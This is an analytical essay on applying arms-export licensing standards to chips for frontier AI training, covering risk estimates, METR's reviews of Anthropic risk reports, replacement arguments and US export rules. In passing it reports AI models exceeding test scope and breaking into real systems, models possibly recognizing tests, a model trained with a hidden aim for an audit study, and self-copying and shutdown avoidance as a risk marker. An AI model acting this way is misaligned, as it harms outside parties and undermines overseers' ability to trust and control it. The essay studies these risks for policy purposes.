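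Older polls are mainly of historical interest. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), Müller and Bostrom surveyed experts in 2012 and 2013. The experts put the chance that human-level AI would be "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity at about one in three. "Bad" could include outcomes far less severe than extinction, and the respondents mostly expected such systems to be decades away.

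The newest evidence includes fewer probabilities. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping frontier development, though they may have had reasons other than extinction risk. Two months earlier, Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher, had warned of a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was supporting a warning by Anthropic's head of alignment science, who had put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

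Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, objects that such figures sound scientific but have no data behind them. She is right that they aren't calculated from the frequency of past extinctions, which is a good reason not to treat 10% as a measurement. But the true figure could be lower or higher, so the lack of data is no reason to assume that the danger is small.

Asking language models doesn't help much either. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 language models from 33 developers to the survey question. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. The answers vary far less than those of human experts, but the models were trained on much of the same text, including the human estimates, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

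### Specialists and generalist forecasters

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that compared specialists in particular dangers with "superforecasters", generalists who had been unusually accurate on earlier political and economic questions. The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among the specialists and 0.38% among the superforecasters. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between their estimates.

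The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply to look for the source of their disagreement. The worried participants, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, most of them superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. A 1% threshold would lie between the two groups' estimates, as it does between LeCun's and Bengio's.

Much of the disagreement was about starting points. The sceptics began with the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that killing everyone is very hard, so they wanted strong evidence before raising their estimates far above zero. The worried participants began with cases in which a more intelligent species had displaced less intelligent ones. People with such different starting points can read the same test result and both adjust their estimates in the same direction without getting much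 closer.

The participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best candidates was a finding by METR or a similar group that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. They expected that learning whether a group had found this would close only about one percentage point of the 20-point gap.

Later events are some evidence that both groups expected AI to progress too slowly. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. Sceptics who relied on slow progress should therefore be less confident, but the specialists' better forecast about a mathematics contest doesn't show that they are right about extinction.

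The forecasts at least make the threat credible in Gardiner's sense. Even the sceptics' estimate of 0.12% is more than ten times the bottom of the range in the chip example, and the institute had chosen them partly for their doubts.

### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

In August 2026 Anthropic published a *Risk Report* (2026) on its own models. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. A blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says the company had raised its rating of this danger from "very low" to "low".

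The company argues that its models are unlikely to have strong abilities that they hide. It also considers serious, unnoticed misalignment very unlikely, partly because experience with earlier models revealed none. If something did go wrong, it argues, monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also lists weaknesses in this argument. For example, abilities or tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, or models might recognize tests more often than the company believes.

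In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave METR's assessment in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the safeguards and to the training meant to make the models behave well. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell.

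Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight, and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it did neither.

The reason for the "low" verdict matters more to a licensing official than the verdict itself. A company orders chips for a frontier training run to build a more capable model. If today's models are safe mainly because their capabilities are limited, the shipment would help remove that protection. The official can't apply the verdict to the next model without other evidence that the safeguards work.

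### Tests and incidents in place of a record

AI has no past catastrophe to study, but it has a growing record of smaller failures. In a test by the UK government's AI Security Institute, the AI model Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The testers deliberately gave it internet access, and it ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, it went beyond the test and took actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

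If the runs were independent, nine in 43 implies an underlying rate between 11% and 35% under those conditions. That is a far better estimate than anyone has of the probability of extinction. But it measures the tendency to overstep in one kind of test, and nobody knows how to convert that into a probability of catastrophe.

The record also depends heavily on who searches for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration mistake had connected them. The company found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this scan missed a batch of transcripts containing a fourth case. A wider search of roughly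 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

The evidence about AI models is in some respects better than the evidence from Yemen. Investigators of an airstrike may never learn what the pilot's commanders knew, while an AI company can read a transcript of nearly every step its model took. But the UN and human rights groups could report on the strikes from the ground, whereas most of the evidence about AI models is held by the companies that want the chips.

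Even an outside evaluator with good access may be unable to share what it finds. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR saw extensive private evidence, but Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason, a respectable one, was to protect information that could help other developers move faster. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it all might not have settled the question.

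Experience with a model after its release can also help. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), on an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, relied partly on experience from the public's use of the model, and METR would have been less confident without it. An official considering chips for a model that doesn't exist yet has no such experience to rely on.

A failed test is also much stronger evidence of danger than a passed test is of safety. Suppose a dangerous model would fail a certain test 20% of the time, and a safe one 1% of the time. The table gives the probability that the model is dangerous before and after one test.

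| Before the test | After a pass | After a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.008% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 0.8% | 17% |
| 20% | 17% | 83% |

Passing a test barely changes the estimates, because most dangerous models would pass too. Failing one raises every estimate sharply, but the sceptic's is still only 0.2%, below a 1% threshold, while the pessimist's is far above it. Many independent tests would eventually bring the two estimates together. In practice, there are few tests, they resemble one another, and a model might pass all of them only because it recognizes that it is being tested.

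Tests and incidents can partly substitute for a record of violations. They can show that a danger is real, or that a company reacts badly when something goes wrong, and an official could reasonably refuse on that basis. They are much less useful for clearing a company of suspicion.

### Who benefits from not knowing

*Requiem for Risk* (Stavrianakis 2019) argues that British arms licensing has tended to favour sales when evidence is missing. Stavrianakis argues that risk has worked as a "permissive technology" in arms exports, whereas scholars of security usually study it as a reason governments give for acting early, such as restricting a suspect who has committed no crime. Her example is British sales to Saudi Arabia during the war in Yemen. In her account, risk assessments are a way of managing what officials know and don't know that allows the trade to continue. The database column that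 British officials never filled in fits her argument, since they could not report a pattern of unlawful strikes without first judging whether individual strikes were unlawful.

The government argued that licensing is a prediction, not a trial of past strikes. The High Court accepted this in 2017 and found the licensing process rigorous. After the Court of Appeal faulted the process on the question of past violations, officials assessed the incidents one by one, and in 2023 the High Court rejected a second challenge from Campaign Against Arms Trade. Supporters of licensing can also argue that a state that refused every sale it had doubts about would leave some countries unable to defend themselves.

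This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the process was a sham, but a weaker one to Stavrianakis, because the ministers who wanted the sales also controlled which questions officials investigated, and officials investigated this one only because a lawsuit forced them to.

The same thing could easily happen with AI. METR judged that the risk was low but also that Anthropic had not ruled out misalignment, so a government could quote the first judgement to approve a chip order or the second to refuse it. If only positive evidence of danger can block a sale, companies would also learn not to look for it, because a company that runs no tests is less likely to lose sales than one that runs them and publishes a failure.

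A licensing office could remove that incentive by distinguishing gaps that the applicant could fill from gaps that nobody can. If the applicant has skipped an available test, or won't let an independent evaluator show the results to the office in confidence, the office should count the gap against the applicant. This is a limited form of the Wingspread burden of proof. It resembles the EU's rule that member states may license an export only if they have reliable knowledge of its end use.

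Other gaps will remain after a company has done everything anyone can reasonably ask. For example, no current test can establish how a model that has not yet been trained will behave. A government that refuses an export on that ground would have to refuse every comparable company too, until the science improves. That would be a ban on exporting chips for frontier training, and the government should openly defend it as one, including against the objection that a ban could itself create a catastrophic danger.

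## Which probability counts: the whole danger or one export's addition to it

Suppose officials have agreed on the probability that frontier AI training leads to a catastrophe. A chipmaker applying for an export licence could accept their figure but argue that its own order adds almost nothing to it. To answer, the officials have to decide whether to compare the threshold with the total probability or with the amount that one export adds.

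Suppose a militia that already has plenty of weapons wants to buy 500 rifles. If it gets them, there might be a 50% chance that it massacres the people of a nearby town, and a 20% chance that it does so using the new rifles. Without them, the chance of a massacre might still be 49%. The whole danger is 50%, the chance of involvement is 20%, and the added risk is one percentage point. If the threshold for refusal is 10%, the exporter must refuse when officials consider the whole danger or involvement, but may sell when they consider added risk.

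### What the arms rules count

Under Article 7 of the Arms Trade Treaty, officials assess whether someone could use the goods to "commit or facilitate" a violation. The EU's clear-risk test has used the same phrase since its 2025 amendment. Both tests therefore concern the chance that the goods will be involved in a violation. Officials don't have to show that the violation would not happen without the goods.

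The goods can also contribute to a violation indirectly. Casey-Maslen and colleagues give the example of weapons that soldiers use to round up people whom they later execute by other means. The Court of Appeal in The Hague (2024) reasoned similarly about the F-35, writing that there would still have been a clear risk even if Israel's jets had only supported troops on the ground. The judges pointed to the treaty's word "facilitate", which the EU test did not yet contain.

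Casey-Maslen and colleagues use the International Law Commission's rule on states that help other states break the law to decide how small a contribution still counts. Under that rule, help is sufficient "if it contributed significantly to that act", even if it was not essential. A state can therefore be complicit in a violation that would have happened anyway. The commentators conclude that "facilitate" in the treaty also implies a significant contribution, since it would be strange for it to demand a stricter causal link than general international law does.

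Compensation depends more on what would have happened anyway. A state whose help played a minor part in the injury owes only for that part, and if the violation would clearly have occurred without its help, it does not have to compensate for the violation itself. If the violation was impossible without its help, it may share responsibility for the whole injury. The *Guiding Principles on Shared Responsibility in International Law* (2023), a set of proposals by legal scholars, also cover knowing help that contributes to an "indivisible" injury, one that cannot be divided among the states that caused it. Human extinction would be an indivisible injury, but no one would be left to claim compensation.

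The complicity rule is only a guide to what "facilitate" means, because it requires the helping state to know the circumstances and intend to assist, whereas a licensing official has to act on a risk. Vlas (2025), the advocate general who advised the Dutch Supreme Court on the F-35 case, set the commission's articles aside because they played no role in the case. Nobody has said what percentage makes a contribution significant.

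### One order for chips

Suppose there is a 5% chance that frontier training kills all eight billion people, and that one order of chips would supply 2% of the compute used for it. The order's proportional share of the danger is 5% × 2%, or one in a thousand. Suppose also that if the exporter refused, rivals would replace 90% of the chips. The export then adds a tenth of that share, a risk of one in ten thousand, or 800,000 expected deaths.

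This arithmetic depends on four assumptions:

- all of the danger comes from frontier training
- the danger rises in proportion to the compute
- a rival's chips are exactly as dangerous as the exporter's
- apart from replacing the chips, nobody behaves differently because of the refusal

The chance of involvement depends on how the buyers use their chips. If 50 separate companies each have 2% of the compute, and only one of them would cause the catastrophe, the chance that this order's buyer causes it is 0.1% (2% of the overall 5% risk). But if all the chips go into one project, this order contributes to any catastrophe the project causes, so the chance of involvement is the full 5%. Whether the law would then count the exporter as facilitating the harm depends on whether 2% of the chips is a significant contribution.

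### When the danger is not proportional

A model might become dangerous only above a certain level of capability. Belfield (2024) explains in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that regulators already use training compute as a rough proxy for capability, because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it.

If a single project needs at least 99% of its planned compute to cause the catastrophe, refusing 2% of the chips removes the entire 5% danger, provided nobody replaces them. If the project needs only half of its planned compute, the refusal removes none of the danger. If officials don't know the threshold and treat every level up to the full amount as equally likely, there is a 2% chance that the refusal leaves the project below it. The order's share of the danger is then 2% of 5%, which is again 0.1%. So a proportional share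 can be a reasonable estimate for someone who knows nothing about the threshold, even though the true effect is all or nothing.

Chips are also reusable, so a company with 98% of the chips it wanted could train the same model in about 102 days instead of 100. Refusing the export would then delay the danger by two days, and the export's added risk could be close to zero unless someone used those two days to reduce the danger.

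Competition can instead raise the figure. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) lists an AI race among the main sources of danger, because competitive pressure could lead developers to deploy systems unsafely even though this is in nobody's interest. Suppose that a rival company accounts for half of the 5% danger, and that news of the order leads it to cut its safety testing, which makes its models a tenth more dangerous. That adds 0.25 percentage points, two and a half times the order's proportional share. If the order instead gave a careful company such a large lead that its rivals stopped hurrying, the export could reduce the danger.

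Arms law can take account of how other states react to an export. Casey-Maslen and colleagues write that supplying weapons undermines peace and security if it would foreseeably set off a regional arms race. An official who looked only at what the buyer does with the goods would miss this risk.

### "Someone else will sell them"

The 90% replacement figure matters more than anything else in the example, and exporters have an obvious reason to exaggerate it. When Congress voted in 2019 to halt arms sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, Trump administration officials replied that other countries would sell the weapons instead. The Stimson Center, a research institute in Washington, thinks this argument inflates the risks of refusing to sell and distorts policy. In 2014 the British foreign secretary, Philip Hammond, also argued that the Hong Kong police, who had used British tear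 gas on protesters, could buy it from the US.

Christensen, in *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, calls this the inconsequence argument. The best case for it is that the exporting country loses jobs and influence by refusing, which seems pointless if nobody is any safer. Even people who believe that some acts are wrong whatever their results sometimes reason like this. In an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, a soldier is about to murder twenty villagers but offers to spare nineteen if a traveller called Jim kills one. Many people think Jim may do it, but they would not think so if he had to kill someone from another village whom the soldier was going to leave alone. So it seems to matter that the victim would have died anyway.

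But Jim also saves nineteen people. In a variation by Victor Tadros, the soldier intends to kill only one villager, and offers Jim some jellybeans to do it for him. The villager is no worse off if Jim accepts, but accepting still seems plainly wrong.

Christensen notes that Jim has to kill to get his jellybeans, while an arms exporter makes its money even if rebels destroy the weapons the day after delivery. A critic can still object that the exporter is exploiting the victims' vulnerability, unlike a funeral director, who also earns money from other people's misfortune but does so by making it easier to bear.

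The argument is often factually wrong too. According to Christensen, an official who knows that another country is willing to sell also needs to know how much it can deliver, when, at what price, and whether its government might revoke the licence. Price matters because a cheaper seller leaves the buyer with money for more weapons. The buyer presumably chose this supplier for some advantage, so officials should start by assuming that the sale makes a difference.

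Christensen's main reply is that a sale can insult the victims by suggesting that the seller doesn't care what happens to them, and that each new seller adds to the insult. That may be true, but a refusal to supply chips for this reason alone would have little to do with preventing a catastrophe.

### The Dutch warehouse

The Dutch government had an unusually strong version of the replacement argument. The United States owns the F-35 parts in the Dutch warehouse until someone fits them to an aircraft, and there are two other regional warehouses. The government's lawyers argued that a ban would be effectively meaningless because the United States would deliver the parts anyway, according to Daily Sabah's *Dutch government ordered to review F-35 parts export license to Israel* (2025).

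The Court of Appeal in The Hague rejected the argument that other countries would take over the deliveries. It said it could not speculate about whether they would, or judge whether they could lawfully do so, since they have legal duties of their own. It added that the claimants still had an interest in stopping unlawful exports from the Netherlands, even if others might act unlawfully. The court cited the 2019 *Urgenda* climate case, in which the Dutch state could not excuse its emissions on the ground that they added little to the world total. The Dutch Supreme Court later faulted the appeal ruling on a point unrelated to replacement.

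The government's forecast may well have been accurate. In July 2024 a court in The Hague held that the Netherlands could keep sending parts to countries known to supply Israel (NL Times, *Dutch State didn't violate F-35 supply ban to Israel*, 2024). The ban covered only parts whose final destination was known to be Israel. So the parts were easy to replace partly because the government had written its ban so narrowly.

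Britain exempted F-35 parts from its suspension of licences on the grounds that a ban would have too much effect, whereas the Dutch government wanted to keep exporting because a ban would have too little. Britain is the only supplier of some components, including ejection seats and tail sections, according to Males and Steyn (2025), the High Court judges in the Al-Haq case.

### When no supplier makes a difference

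Suppose that 50 suppliers each fill an order like the one above. Their proportional shares add up to the full 5%. But if rivals would replace 90% of any single order, each order adds only 0.01%, for a total of 0.5%. If all 50 suppliers refused together, the danger would fall by the full 5%, so nine-tenths of that reduction is missing from their separate calculations. Adding up all the licences recovers the full risk if it was only split into small shares, but not if each licence's share was also discounted for replacement.

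The philosopher Derek Parfit thought it was a mistake to judge acts only by their separate effects. In one example, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him, so neither shooter makes a difference to whether he dies. Parfit concluded that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, each chip supplier would have to consider what all the suppliers are doing.

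This view is demanding because it can require a supplier to give up a sale even when competitors are certain to step in and the refusal will protect nobody.

Shelly Kagan, another philosopher, tried to solve the problem while still judging acts by their consequences. If a shop orders chickens in batches of 25, most customers who buy one have no effect on the next order, but one in 25 triggers a new batch, so each purchase causes one chicken's death on average. The same reasoning applies to the chips when nobody knows where the capability threshold is, because a 2% chance of making the whole difference counts as much as a certain 2% reduction. Kagan's argument shows why a small contribution can matter, but it doesn't help when a rival would replace the entire order, because the exporter then has no chance of making the difference.

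Julia Nefsky denies that every collective harm has a trigger of this kind. She argues that an act can help prevent a harm without making the difference by itself, as long as it is still uncertain whether enough people will act. A state's refusal to sell could therefore be worthwhile if other supplying states might also refuse, but it achieves nothing if they are all certain to sell.

This seems the most useful of the three views for export licensing, because governments can affect each other's decisions. They negotiate control lists and can ask an ally not to fill an order they have refused. A minister who predicts that the allies will sell, but has never asked them not to, has weak evidence for the prediction.

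### Few sellers, long queues

Replacement is also less certain when few companies can make the item. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (2021) models what happens when a supplier cuts production. Suppose a supplier has 10% of its market and provides half of an input that a customer needs. If the supplier's production falls by a fifth and the customer can't buy the input elsewhere, the customer would lose 10% of its own output. The model reduces that loss to 1% on the assumption that other firms can make up most of the shortfall.

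In this model, the unreplaced part of the loss equals the supplier's market share. The 90% replacement in the chip example therefore fits a supplier with 10% of the market. If the supplier had 80%, rivals would replace only 20%, and the added risk would rise from 0.01% to 0.08%, or 6.4 million expected deaths. This is a rough guide because the model describes a general fall in production, whereas a single refused buyer might get the same company's chips through a reseller.

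Belfield reported in 2024 that many steps in the AI supply chain had only one to three companies, while each dual-use good on the nuclear suppliers' list had between 6 and 59 manufacturers. On those figures, the excuse that someone else will make the sale is weaker for an AI supplier than for most nuclear suppliers.

Belfield also described the most advanced chips as scarce. If rival makers have no spare stock, they can't easily replace a refused order. But the exporter's own chips will go to the next customer in the queue. If that customer also trains frontier models, the refusal moves the danger to another company and may not reduce it. To lower the total danger, the government would have to apply the same rule to every customer that trains such models.

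### What happens to the threshold

A 1% threshold means something different for each probability. The last column gives the figure equivalent to a 1% limit on the whole danger.

| Probability | Value for the chip order | Decision with a 1% threshold | Equivalent threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole danger | 5% | Refuse | 1% |
| Involvement, one giant project | 5% | Refuse | 1% |
| Involvement, 50 separate companies | 0.1% | License | 0.02% |
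| Added risk | 0.01% | License | 0.002%, or 1 in 50,000 |

A test based on the whole danger would cover every supplier to a project, even one that sells it door handles, so it needs a rule about significant contributions to be workable. A test based on involvement largely avoids guesses about what rival suppliers would do, but it can forbid a sale when refusing would do no good. A test based on added risk best measures what a refusal would achieve, but that risk is the hardest of the three to estimate.

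Officials who count only the risk an export adds must also count only the benefits it adds. In the earlier example, the new model would save an expected 10,000 lives. If rivals replace 90% of the chips, they also provide 90% of that benefit, so refusing the export would forgo only 1,000 of those lives and prevent 800,000 expected deaths. Without any replacement, refusing would forgo all 10,000 and prevent 8 million expected deaths. The ratio is 800 to 1 either way. Replacement reduces the added risk from 0.1% to 0.01% and the threshold from about one in 800,000 to about one in 8 million.

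An exporter that discounts the harm because rivals would sell anyway must therefore discount the model's benefits too. Refusing still loses the exporter its profit, and it may damage its country's alliances or let a less careful supplier take over. That last risk is a real reason to hesitate, and officials can ask for evidence of it. If the rivals are just as careful and would replace every chip, refusing prevents no deaths and loses no cures. The exporting country's only remaining arguments for the sale are then its alliances and its commercial interests, and the EU's rules do not allow commercial interests to affect the decision.

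## Applying the standards to chips and computing power for frontier AI

The United States has more power over the supply of AI chips than any other country. American companies design most of the advanced ones, and foreign factories use American technology to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses their export. BIS wrote its rules to keep computing power away from hostile governments, and those rules would do little about the chip order in the last example.

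### What an American chip exporter has to show

In a May 2025 policy statement, BIS (2025) concluded that access to chips that train AI models could help China, and other countries under an American arms embargo, with weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. An exporter may therefore need a licence if it has "knowledge" that a model will be used for one of those purposes. This can apply to a sale to a data centre in a friendly country if the centre trains models for Chinese companies, and to American engineers who help with the training. Knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, as in the bureau's nuclear rules, so a 5% chance of weapons use would probably not be enough to require a licence.

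Direct sales to China come under separate rules. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips up to roughly the level of Nvidia's H200, which dates from 2024. To qualify, the exporter must certify, among other things, that:

- American customers will not have to wait longer for their own chips
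- total shipments of the product to China and Macau will be no more than half of shipments to American customers
- the buyer will screen anyone who uses the chips remotely
- an independent American laboratory will confirm the chips' technical specifications before they leave

More powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do sales to Chinese companies' operations in other countries. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that in May BIS confirmed that sales to those operations need a licence wherever they are.

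The volumes can be very large. An H200 is rated at about 990 trillion operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps 40% of that, so about 29,000 of them could carry out 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, the amount above which California's AI law treats a model as "frontier". BIS approved licences for more than 879,000 chips between December 2025 and May 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). If they were all as fast as the H200, they could power 30 such training runs at once. The limit of half of American sales wouldn't prevent this, because it rises whenever American companies buy more.

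However, the records mark these licences "Approved, not shipped". Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) reports that Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200 family in its third quarter but is no longer shipping them.

Until November 2026 Chinese companies could also rent computing power that they weren't allowed to buy. BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that its export rules did not cover computing power supplied over the internet, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows that the chips are going to a data centre anywhere in the world that will supply a significant volume of computing power to companies headquartered in China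 or another embargoed country. BIS reviews licence applications case by case. Shopping and social-media recommendation systems are exempt.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of chip speed. That equals about 760 H200s, which would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. The rule therefore covers projects far smaller than a frontier training run.

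The November rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Nuclear Suppliers Group uses the same phrase for equipment that could help build a bomb. Companies with American headquarters are exempt in these five countries if the exporter reports the transactions.

### Accidents and customers at home

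BIS explains the November rule by listing ways advanced AI could threaten the United States: better conventional weapons and weapons of mass destruction, coordinated espionage and cyberattacks, theft of algorithms, and disinformation. Each of these threats requires a hostile person or government. Neither the May 2025 statement nor the two 2026 rules make a licence depend on the chance that a well-meaning company will lose control of its model. The January rule requires an independent laboratory to test the chips, but not the models the buyer will train on them.

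The rules also don't cover a domestic customer's training run. An American company that buys 100,000 chips for a data centre in Texas isn't exporting anything, so it needs no export licence that BIS could refuse. The January rule protects American orders by requiring that sales to China not delay them. The May 2025 statement applies to people working inside the United States only when they help to train models for parties from embargoed countries.

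In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide and controlled the export of some trained models, but would not have restricted domestic training. BIS never enforced it, and the November rule formally rescinded it.

If the AI company in the example is American and trains its model at home, its order needs no licence. If the company is Chinese, BIS reviews the order, but the review concerns what China might do with the model.

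### California and New York

Two state laws address catastrophic accidents, but they bind AI developers, not their suppliers. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. New York's legislature passed a stricter version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, but the governor negotiated amendments that brought it close to SB 53.

| Law | Probability | Harm | Duty |
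|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | "Foreseeable and material risk" | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from one incident | Large developers publish how they assess and manage the risk |
| RAISE Act, June 2025 version | "Unreasonable risk" | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Large developers may not release the model |
| RAISE Act, as amended | As in California | As in California | Close to California's |

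None of these versions gives a probability. Presumably "foreseeable" excludes the anonymous letter about the office servers and "material" excludes trivial risks, but a developer could argue either way about whether a 0.1% chance of extinction qualifies. The size of the harm only determines whether the definition applies, so an accident that kills 51 people falls into the same category as one that kills everybody. The Arms Trade Treaty similarly treats all serious violations alike.

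California's definition solves a problem that the treaty leaves open, because it lists the kinds of incident that count. These include a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon, a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading the control of its developer or user. The last clause doesn't require anyone to have broken the law, and a government that wanted its chip rules to cover accidents could copy it.

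The duties are light, though. A developer that finds a catastrophic risk under SB 53 has to explain how it is managing the risk but doesn't have to stop training. New York's original ban applied only to releasing a model, so it would come too late if the danger arose during training. A chipmaker can lawfully supply a developer that is violating either law.

### The chip order under five rules

Suppose a government adopted a rule that covered chips, accidents and domestic customers. The order from the last example contributes to a 5% risk of killing everyone. Allowing for replacement by rivals, the order itself adds a risk of 0.01%. If it were refused, the new model would be expected to save 1,000 fewer lives.

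The table uses the full 5%, the figure most favourable to refusal, for the two tests based only on probability. The severity-adjusted threshold has a floor of one in a million, which applies to all of a year's licences combined so that nobody can split an order to get under it. The presumption of denial starts at 10²⁶ operations, and the table assumes the buyer's training run exceeds this.

| Rule | What officials look at | Verdict | Fact that would change it |
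|---|---|---|---|
| Clear risk | A danger of up to 5%, on disputed evidence | Probably license | Solid evidence that this buyer's models could cause a grave harm |
| More likely than not | A danger of up to 5% | License | Evidence that the danger is above 50% |
| Balancing | 800,000 expected deaths against 1,000 lives saved | Refuse | A benefit worth more than 800,000 lives |
| Severity-adjusted threshold with a floor | An added risk of 0.01% | Refuse | A chance of about 0.01% that refusing would itself lead to catastrophe |
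| Presumption of denial | The size of the training run | Refuse | A smaller run, or special reasons for an exception |

An official who wanted to refuse an export under the clear-risk rule might do better to cite cyberattacks than extinction. There is good evidence that some models have broken into outside systems during tests, but no solid evidence that frontier training will kill everyone. If a company's model has done this and its next one could plausibly shut down hospitals in a cyberattack, that harm might count as a clear risk even if extinction does not. The refusal would be correct, but the stated reason would cover only part of the danger, and the company could apply again once it fixed its cybersecurity problem.

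Under the "more likely than not" rule, a government would stop the order only if it put the risk of disaster above 50%, which is ten times the 5% in the example. Even Bengio's estimate of 20% would not be enough.

The balancing rule and the severity-adjusted threshold use the same arithmetic, since the threshold is the probability at which the two sides of the balance are equal. They differ in when officials decide what to count. An official who balances case by case might accept a claim that no one can check, such as that the model will deter a war, and license the chips. A threshold set in advance can come with a rule about how much evidence such a claim needs.

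The severity-adjusted verdict is less certain than the table suggests. The added risk is 100 times the floor, so small errors in the estimate would not change the verdict. But a similar danger from refusing the export would reverse it, so the rule settles the question only if the evidence shows that one danger is clearly larger than the other.

Under the presumption of denial, officials do not have to make any of these estimates for an individual order. They need to know how much compute the buyer's project will use, which they can check against the number of chips and the electricity supply. Someone still has to choose the scale at which the presumption applies, and that choice depends on the same disputed probabilities. Like the missile regime's limits, a fixed number of operations becomes outdated, in this case because developers learn to get more from each operation. A developer could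 also train ten models at 9 × 10²⁵ operations each and combine them, so officials would have to count the whole project's compute.

### Mitigation and whether it works

A government could license the order with conditions instead of approving it outright or refusing it. Outside experts would evaluate the company's models, the exporter would deliver the chips in stages, the data centre would report how much compute each training run uses, and the government could suspend the work.

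BIS already imposes conditions that resemble some of these. Its January rule requires independent testing of the chips, a list of remote users from embargoed countries and a limit on total shipments. BIS could similarly require an independent evaluation of the buyer's latest model, if it could find enough qualified evaluators.

Suppose the exporter delivers the order in four batches, and outside evaluators test the company's newest model before each of the last three. As in the earlier example, a dangerous model fails the test 20% of the time and a safe one fails 1% of the time. Suppose also that stopping deliveries after a failure prevents the catastrophe.

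If the three tests are independent, they catch 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%, of dangerous models, and the order's added risk falls from 0.01% to about 0.005%. About 3% of safe projects also lose their chips. If the tests all miss the same models, they catch only 20%, and the risk falls to 0.008%. Both figures are far above a floor of one in a million, which would take 21 independent tests to reach.

The assumption that stopping deliveries prevents the catastrophe is optimistic, because a company that already has three-quarters of its chips can make up for the missing ones by training for longer. Staged delivery works best if the early batches are too small for a dangerous training run, but this is difficult to arrange because nobody knows how large a dangerous run is.

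The power to suspend depends on who holds the chips. A supplier that rents out computing power can cut off access within minutes. A supplier that has shipped chips to a buyer's own building can do little except withhold support and future orders. BIS relies on that kind of pressure in its November rule, which gives data centres already serving Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". That threat may worry a business that wants more chips, but it would not stop a training run that is already going wrong.

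Officials can check fairly easily whether a company is complying with these conditions. Inspectors can count chips, compare a data centre's reports with its electricity use, and order a surprise shutdown to see how long it takes. It is much harder to verify that the conditions lower the risk. British officials could at least have checked the Saudi assurances against later airstrikes, but there is no comparable record of AI catastrophes to check these conditions against.

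A partial substitute is to plant a problem in a model and see whether evaluators find it. In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden aim and had four teams look for it. Three teams found it, but the fourth, which could use the model only as an ordinary customer would, did not. This is evidence that evaluators need deep access, which a licence could require. But because the researchers knew what they had hidden, the experiment can't show how often evaluators would miss a problem nobody had thought of.

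Officials can verify that a safeguard works against particular failures they understand, and should lower their estimate of the risk from those failures accordingly. They should give the safeguard much less credit against failures they don't understand. A shutdown switch deserves more credit than a better training method because it can work even if nobody knows why a model has gone wrong, provided someone notices in time and the model hasn't copied itself elsewhere.

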